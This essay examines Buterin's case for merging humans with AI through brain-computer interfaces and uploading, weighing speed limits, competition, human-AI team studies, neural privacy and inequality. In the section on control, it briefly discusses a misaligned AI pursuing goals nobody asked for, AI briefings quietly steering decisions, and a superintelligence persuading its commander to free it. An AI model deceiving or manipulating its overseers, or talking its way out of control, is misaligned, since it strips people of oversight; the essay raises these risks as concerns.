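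If an implant cut the person's reading and typing to 0.005 seconds, each decision would take 2.007 seconds. The pair would be 3.5 times faster than before but still about 1,000 times slower than the AI alone. Even an implant with no delay would leave the two seconds of thought.

The person could instead review only some of the steps. If *h* is the time one review takes, *a* is the AI's time per step and *n* is the number of steps per review, the pair takes 1 + *h*/(*n* × *a*) times as long as the AI alone. For a task of 1,000 steps, this gives:

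| Arrangement | Total time | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 s | – |
| Keyboard, person reviews every step | 7,002 s (nearly 2 hours) | about 3,500 times as long |
| Implant, person reviews every step | 2,007 s (33 minutes) | about 1,000 times as long |
| Keyboard, person reviews one step | 9 s | 4.5 times as long |
| Implant, person reviews one step | 4 s | twice as long |

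Reviewing less often saves far more time than the implant does. Someone who reviews one step in 10,000 from an ordinary keyboard slows the AI by only 35%, which is less than someone who reviews one in 1,000 through the implant. The example is also optimistic about how well a person can judge the AI's previous 999 steps in two seconds. Buterin's own competition argument still applies too, because a rival that dropped the reviews would be twice as fast as the person and AI using the implant.

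### The wrong substrate

In June 2026 an OpenAI staff member known as roon objected that the brain is the wrong substrate, meaning the physical material that does the thinking. The worked example supports this objection, because once the keyboard is removed, neurons account for almost all the remaining time.

A defender of merging could reply that an implant that adds no speed is still worth having because it takes less effort. Jiang counts lower physical effort among the real benefits of better implants. Card and colleagues' participant switched from voicing words to mouthing them because it was less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50. Healthy people have less to gain, since typing barely tires them, but if asking an AI took no more effort than remembering a fact, they might do it hundreds of times a day and make better decisions. That would be valuable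 augmentation, though it would not close the gap with a machine that thinks a thousand times faster.

People could also set the goals and leave the individual steps to an AI, much as they already do with their own bodies. In Jiang's example, someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses a few moves per second, while trained reflexes and touch guide the fingers. This is the most promising reply for the near future, because it works with a slow stream of human choices. But it weakens the case for implants in particular. Zheng and Meister note that most paralysed people can still speak, and that a robot that predicts its user's wishes would need only a few words to fetch a beer. If goals take so few bits, people can state them into a microphone, and Buterin's editing tools may achieve most of what his implants would.

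Uploading would answer roon directly, because a computer could run a copy of a brain faster than the original. Nobody knows why conscious thought is so slow, but Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer one body through one place, which would explain why people follow a single train of thought. A faithful copy would presumably do the same, but at a thousand times normal speed, its 10 bits per second would become 10,000.

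Nobody can emulate a human brain today, but *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* estimates that it may become possible around 2040. The calculation estimates how many operations per second about 10<sup>11</sup> brain cells perform, counting at least 10<sup>7</sup> proteins or ribosomes in each cell as computing units. The 2040 date is for when computers will be powerful enough, and uploading a person also requires a detailed scan of their brain. Zheng and Meister put the number of connections between neurons at about 10<sup>14</sup>, and calculate that recording the strength of each would take at most about 50 terabytes. A few ordinary hard drives could hold that much, so the harder problem is measuring the connections. Even if the estimate is right, 2040 is more than a decade too late for the short timelines Buterin now takes seriously.

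## Whether merged humans would stay in control, and at what risk

Buterin has another argument for merging that depends less on speed. He wrote in 2023 that if people give feedback at each step of decision-making, they have less reason to hand the high-level planning to the AI, and the AI is then less likely to act on its own in ways completely at odds with human values.

A company that wants a new antibiotic could tell an AI to find one within a month and let it choose the intermediate goals, such as getting more laboratory time or more money. Or a chemist could look at each result and set the next goal herself. If she does the planning, a badly aligned AI has fewer chances to pursue something nobody asked for. Better interfaces help because people often delegate to save effort. If answering the AI's questions took almost no effort, the chemist could answer many more of them.

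But saving effort is only one reason to delegate. Once the AI plans better than the chemist, the company will get its antibiotic sooner by letting the AI plan, however good her interface is. The safety argument applies while people are still involved in the decisions, but keeping them involved requires something else.

### Deciding on an AI's advice

A person can also make every decision and still have little control. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) gave the example of a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings, which the reader thought started to look like a disguised handoff of the decisions.

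A merged person would be in a similar position. Buterin wants BCIs to make it easier for a computer to gather facts and give suggestions, so the AI would supply much of the information behind the person's decisions. He also thought a superintelligent machine could talk its human commander into freeing it. A device that writes to the brain might let the machine persuade people more directly than talking does. Human feedback can catch an AI's misunderstandings, but it protects much less against an AI that is trying to deceive the person.

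### The bird in the aeroplane

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, told him that merging seemed like a false hope. Buterin had argued that superintelligence will end up running the world, because AIs improve quickly and humans slowly, and that the open question was whether it would be AI or human superintelligence. He admitted that he could be totally wrong about how to reach human superintelligence, and suggested exploring about ten paths at once.

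Wiblin doubted that merging would come in time. He thought very dangerous AGI with no human component might well exist within five or ten years, and he expected brain-computer interfaces to take longer. Buterin did not address the timing in his answer, and events since then have mostly been consistent with Wiblin's view. By 2026 the best speech implant worked at about a third of conversational speed, while AI was making major mathematical discoveries.

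Wiblin also compared merging humans with AI to building an aircraft around a bird. Giving the bird something to do would only make the aircraft slower than a pure machine. He expected the human brain to be a similar burden, because it changes little and did not evolve to work with machines. The pressures that make companies and countries adopt AI would then also make them drop the human.

Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, so engineers can treat it as a maths problem and make progress with almost no social context. But success in the world often depends on political games. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's theory that such games were the main force behind the evolution of human intelligence, so people are already well adapted to complicated social settings. He added that developers are in a sense already building the aeroplane around a bird, since they train AI on terabytes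 of human-made text and video.

The point about training data can also count against Buterin, because people contribute that data in advance. An AI that has learned to negotiate from human writing can negotiate without a human. Buterin's reply works only if people have some social ability that AI cannot learn from what they have written and recorded.

Buterin was unsure that a human advantage would survive competition. He cited Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy of uploaded minds. Even if almost none want to reproduce, the few that do eventually take over the population, until nobody has resources left for leisure. Each mind has to pay for the computation it runs on, and Buterin feared that the ones able to pay would be less and less conscious. He said that in such a world his first instinct might be to board a spacecraft and leave at 99% of the speed of light. So uploading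 could close the gap in speed, but it would not protect people from competition.

### Whether a person still adds anything

Two months after Buterin's essay, Scott Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that humans and AIs would not merge by default. He noted that people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even though surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm. He also distinguished merging from having a brain-computer interface. In his view, a calculator in the head is not much better than one in the hand, whereas a real merger would mean rewiring every section of the brain until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still the person's own. Buterin uses "merging" more broadly, so this objection applies to the later steps of his plan but not to the editing tools.

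Alexander's evidence that the human would become useless came from chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, grandmasters working with chess engines could beat engines alone, but after that the humans added nothing. Alexander thought AI in general might go through a similar ten-year period, but that it would end long before anyone could merge. A few eccentric rich people might still merge, but they would remain behind the AIs and only slightly ahead of everyone else.

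Experiments on tasks other than chess show a related pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. Combinations fell short in decision-making tasks and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

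The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI in them was far weaker than today's. The results for creative work fit Buterin's enthusiasm for editing tools. The other results count against merging with a superintelligence, which by definition outperforms people at nearly everything.

A later experiment suggests one reason why human-AI combinations underperform. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues tested chatbots on medical scenarios. Working alone, the language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that didn't use them. Users often left out details that the models needed. This partly supports Buterin, because a better interface might fix such failures of communication. But bringing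 users' scores closer to the AI's own wouldn't show that people add anything to what the AI can do alone.

By late 2026 AI was making major discoveries both with and without human guidance. Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) that the mathematician Carlo Pagano had guided a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents. The conjecture is a set of statistical predictions about class groups, which are objects in number theory. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method that solves a standard logic problem faster than a widely used hypothesis allowed. One of Anthropic's internal models found the core algorithm with no human input.

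We can't tell from the Cohen–Lenstra proof how much Pagano added, because nobody ran a comparison without him. The 3-SAT result is clearer evidence that an AI can find the central idea of a major discovery alone. But mathematical problems, like flight, are easy to specify, so neither case tests Buterin's claim about social judgement.

### Keeping people in by rule

If people eventually contribute nothing to a human-AI hybrid, merged humans will stay in charge only if something stops their rivals from using AI alone. Wiblin thought this depended on whether anyone could ban pure AGI and require hybrids at all times, which seemed to him "a heavy lift".

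Buterin said earlier in the 80,000 Hours interview that if BCIs attracted billions of dollars of investment, their makers would have an incentive to argue that AI separate from humans is the bad kind. That could help to pass a ban on such AI, but somebody would still have to enforce it everywhere. Buterin also warned that this would take powerful global institutions, which all sorts of people would try to seize for their own ends. They might even ban the genetic enhancement of human intelligence, which he supports. His plan for keeping people in control may therefore need the kind of central authority it was meant to avoid.

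Mowshowitz found a similar gap in a plan from the computer scientist Boaz Barak that does not involve merging. Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AIs, with aligned systems staying ahead of misaligned ones. According to Mowshowitz, even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or implement one. Mowshowitz also quotes roon, the OpenAI employee who objected to the brain as a substrate, as saying that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals were. If roon is right, a company that began with merged workers would face the same pressure to reduce their role.

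Wiblin also questioned whether losing influence would be so bad. He had enjoyed his childhood without understanding what his parents were doing, and could see himself adjusting to a life of play while more capable beings took care of everything. Buterin accepted that people differ on this, but thought many would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep. He gave the example of people with more than ten million dollars who do not retire.

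Wiblin suspected that such people are overrepresented in the news, because those who prefer a quiet life with their families do nothing newsworthy. He accepted that the argument might work even if only a minority felt as Buterin did, since they would be the ones to pursue merging. Buterin agreed, and wondered how people's feelings would change if they could never have an impact again. A motivated minority might be enough to develop the technology, but the people who most wanted power would then gain the most of it.

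### Reading and writing minds

Buterin acknowledges that people worry about merging because it is irreversible and could give the powerful more advantages over everyone else. He says brain-computer interfaces are dangerous because they read from and write to people's minds. To address this, he wants a security-focused open-source movement to take a leading role instead of closed companies and venture capital funds. He also argues that superintelligent AI independent of humans would make all these problems worse.

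That comparison would be decisive if people had to choose between merging and independent AI. But merging does not prevent anyone from building independent AI, so people could face the dangers of both. The comparison is also doubtful for mental privacy. An independent superintelligence could learn a great deal from what people say and do, but an implant would also record their brain activity and could possibly alter that activity.

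People who work on medical uses of neural interfaces already worry about the risks. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) argues that these interfaces could restore autonomy to people with conditions that once seemed untreatable, but that carelessness could deprive people of "sovereignty over the mind". It predicts that neural interfaces will have a greater impact in the coming decade than any other application of AI.

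Open Knowledge Foundation's *Understanding the BCI Stack* (2026) summarises a July panel that examined each layer of brain-computer interface technology. The speakers agreed that current devices cannot literally read minds. However, companies could combine neural data with machine learning to predict and manipulate behaviour, and the risk will grow as devices improve. Pooled brain data might help predict dementia, but insurers, employers or governments could misuse it.

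The panel supports part of Buterin's remedy. Zoe Steine-Hanson of OpenBCI and Christoph Guger of g.tec, whose companies make BCIs, said that open hardware and software help medical research and have let thousands of people take part in hackathons and training workshops. But manufacturers keep some medical devices and some firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's electronics, closed for safety reasons, including rules on electromagnetic interference. This is awkward for Buterin because outsiders most need to inspect the parts that control what a device does to the brain.

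Harry Halpin of the privacy company Nym Technologies wanted open standards, so that devices from different makers work together, and decentralised encryption of both data and metadata. He cited two web privacy measures as warnings: Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked sites not to follow users, failed, and European privacy law left people tired of clicking on consent requests. The panel also criticised makers of wearable devices for using closed formats and denying users their own raw data. The Open Knowledge Foundation concludes that encryption and real user control are more reliable than corporate promises.

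Encryption protects brain data from outsiders, but in a merger the AI has to use the data, so the person still has to trust the AI and whoever controls it. Running the AI on the person's own computer, which Buterin now recommends for other private uses, would help only while the best models fit on such a machine.

Nielsen doubted that openness would give most people control. He could in principle modify his open-source browser, but very few people have the skills and resources to do that, so in practice he is stuck with what he gets. He thought this would become more true as technology took over more of people's lives, leaving them as "techno-chattel" to the toolmakers. A superintelligent AI might rewrite the software on request, but Nielsen expected this to return only some of the control, because specifying what you want is a difficult skill. Open source still benefits people who never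 read the code, because independent experts can check it for faults.

Privacy law offers some protections that openness cannot. California and Colorado extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. California lets people limit how companies use this data, while Colorado protects it only when a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-sensing headsets, to delete data it had collected from a former senator. These measures deal with information that companies take from the brain and do much less about what a future device might write to it.

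### Changes people cannot undo

Buterin's comparison is more convincing on irreversibility. Human extinction would be permanent, and rule by independent AIs might be too. A technology that people can adopt one at a time is less drastic than either.

The steps of his plan also differ in danger because some are harder to reverse. Anyone can close an editing tool. A surgeon may be able to remove an implant, though its owner might by then depend on it for work. An upload whose body no longer exists cannot return to biological life, and Buterin's backups would restore only the digital mind. Open-source code would let people examine the software before deciding, but it would not help anyone who regretted the decision.

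*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that if a society lets AIs make its decisions, the AIs might later hand those decisions back, so people should keep human decision-making institutions in place. Applied to merging, this would mean keeping enough capable people and institutions outside the merger to take over if it went wrong. Those outside would need real power to take over, but Buterin's argument about competition implies that they would gradually lose it.

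### Advantages for the powerful

Buterin responds to the concern about inequality by saying that a divide between "enhanced" and "unenhanced" people already exists, because some can use ChatGPT and others cannot. But a newcomer can start using a chatbot in minutes and get much of the same benefit as earlier users. Brain surgery is harder to get, and late adopters might never catch up with people who had already made themselves far more intelligent.

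Buterin gave a reason to worry about small leads when he discussed competing AIs with 80,000 Hours. If all the AIs grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. A simple model of faster growth is d*x*/d*t* = *x*², where *x* is capability and *t* is time. A leader who starts at 1.1 reaches 110 by *t* = 0.9, while a rival who starts at 1 reaches only 10, so a 10% lead becomes an elevenfold one. The same would happen among merged people if they used their new abilities to improve themselves further.

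Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, expects the billionaires who build and own the computers that digital minds run on to deliberately exclude the masses. The article is about Sam Altman, who in 2017 called merging the best chance of surviving superintelligence, and it does not discuss Buterin. As evidence, Torres cites billionaires' gated communities, bunkers and plans to leave for Mars. These show a taste for separation, but they do not establish that billionaires would refuse customers, since companies also make money by selling to as many people as possible.

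An uploaded person would depend on the owner of the computer running them to keep existing, and the owner could copy, pause or delete them. Open-source software would not solve this unless uploads also controlled the hardware.

### A new species

Torres also objects to what merging would do to the people who could take part. Uploaded minds would have no bodies and would never age. They could share memories and personality traits so easily that Torres predicts they would meld into a digital hive mind. Uploads would be so different from biological humans that they would count as a new species, which Torres calls "digital posthumans". On this view, the people who merged would themselves replace humanity, so merging would not save it from being replaced.

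A defender of Buterin could reply that the technology would not necessarily produce a hive mind. Computers can already exchange files instantly, yet their owners keep most files private, and uploads with good security could do the same with memories. Buterin's emphasis on security is therefore more important than it first appears, because security would help keep people separate as well as protect their private information.

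What uploads value and remember may also matter more than whether they are a different species. Nielsen expects several kinds of posthumanity and thinks Buterin undervalues this variety, which might be better than a single human future. The relationships, curiosity and moral effort that some people care about could continue in a digital mind. But anyone who thinks bodies, ageing and birth are part of being human would reasonably count their disappearance as a loss, even if every upload were happy.

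The defender can also reply that people could choose whether to merge, as Buterin suggested in 2026. Biological humans would then still exist alongside the uploads, though by his 2023 reasoning they would live as pets.
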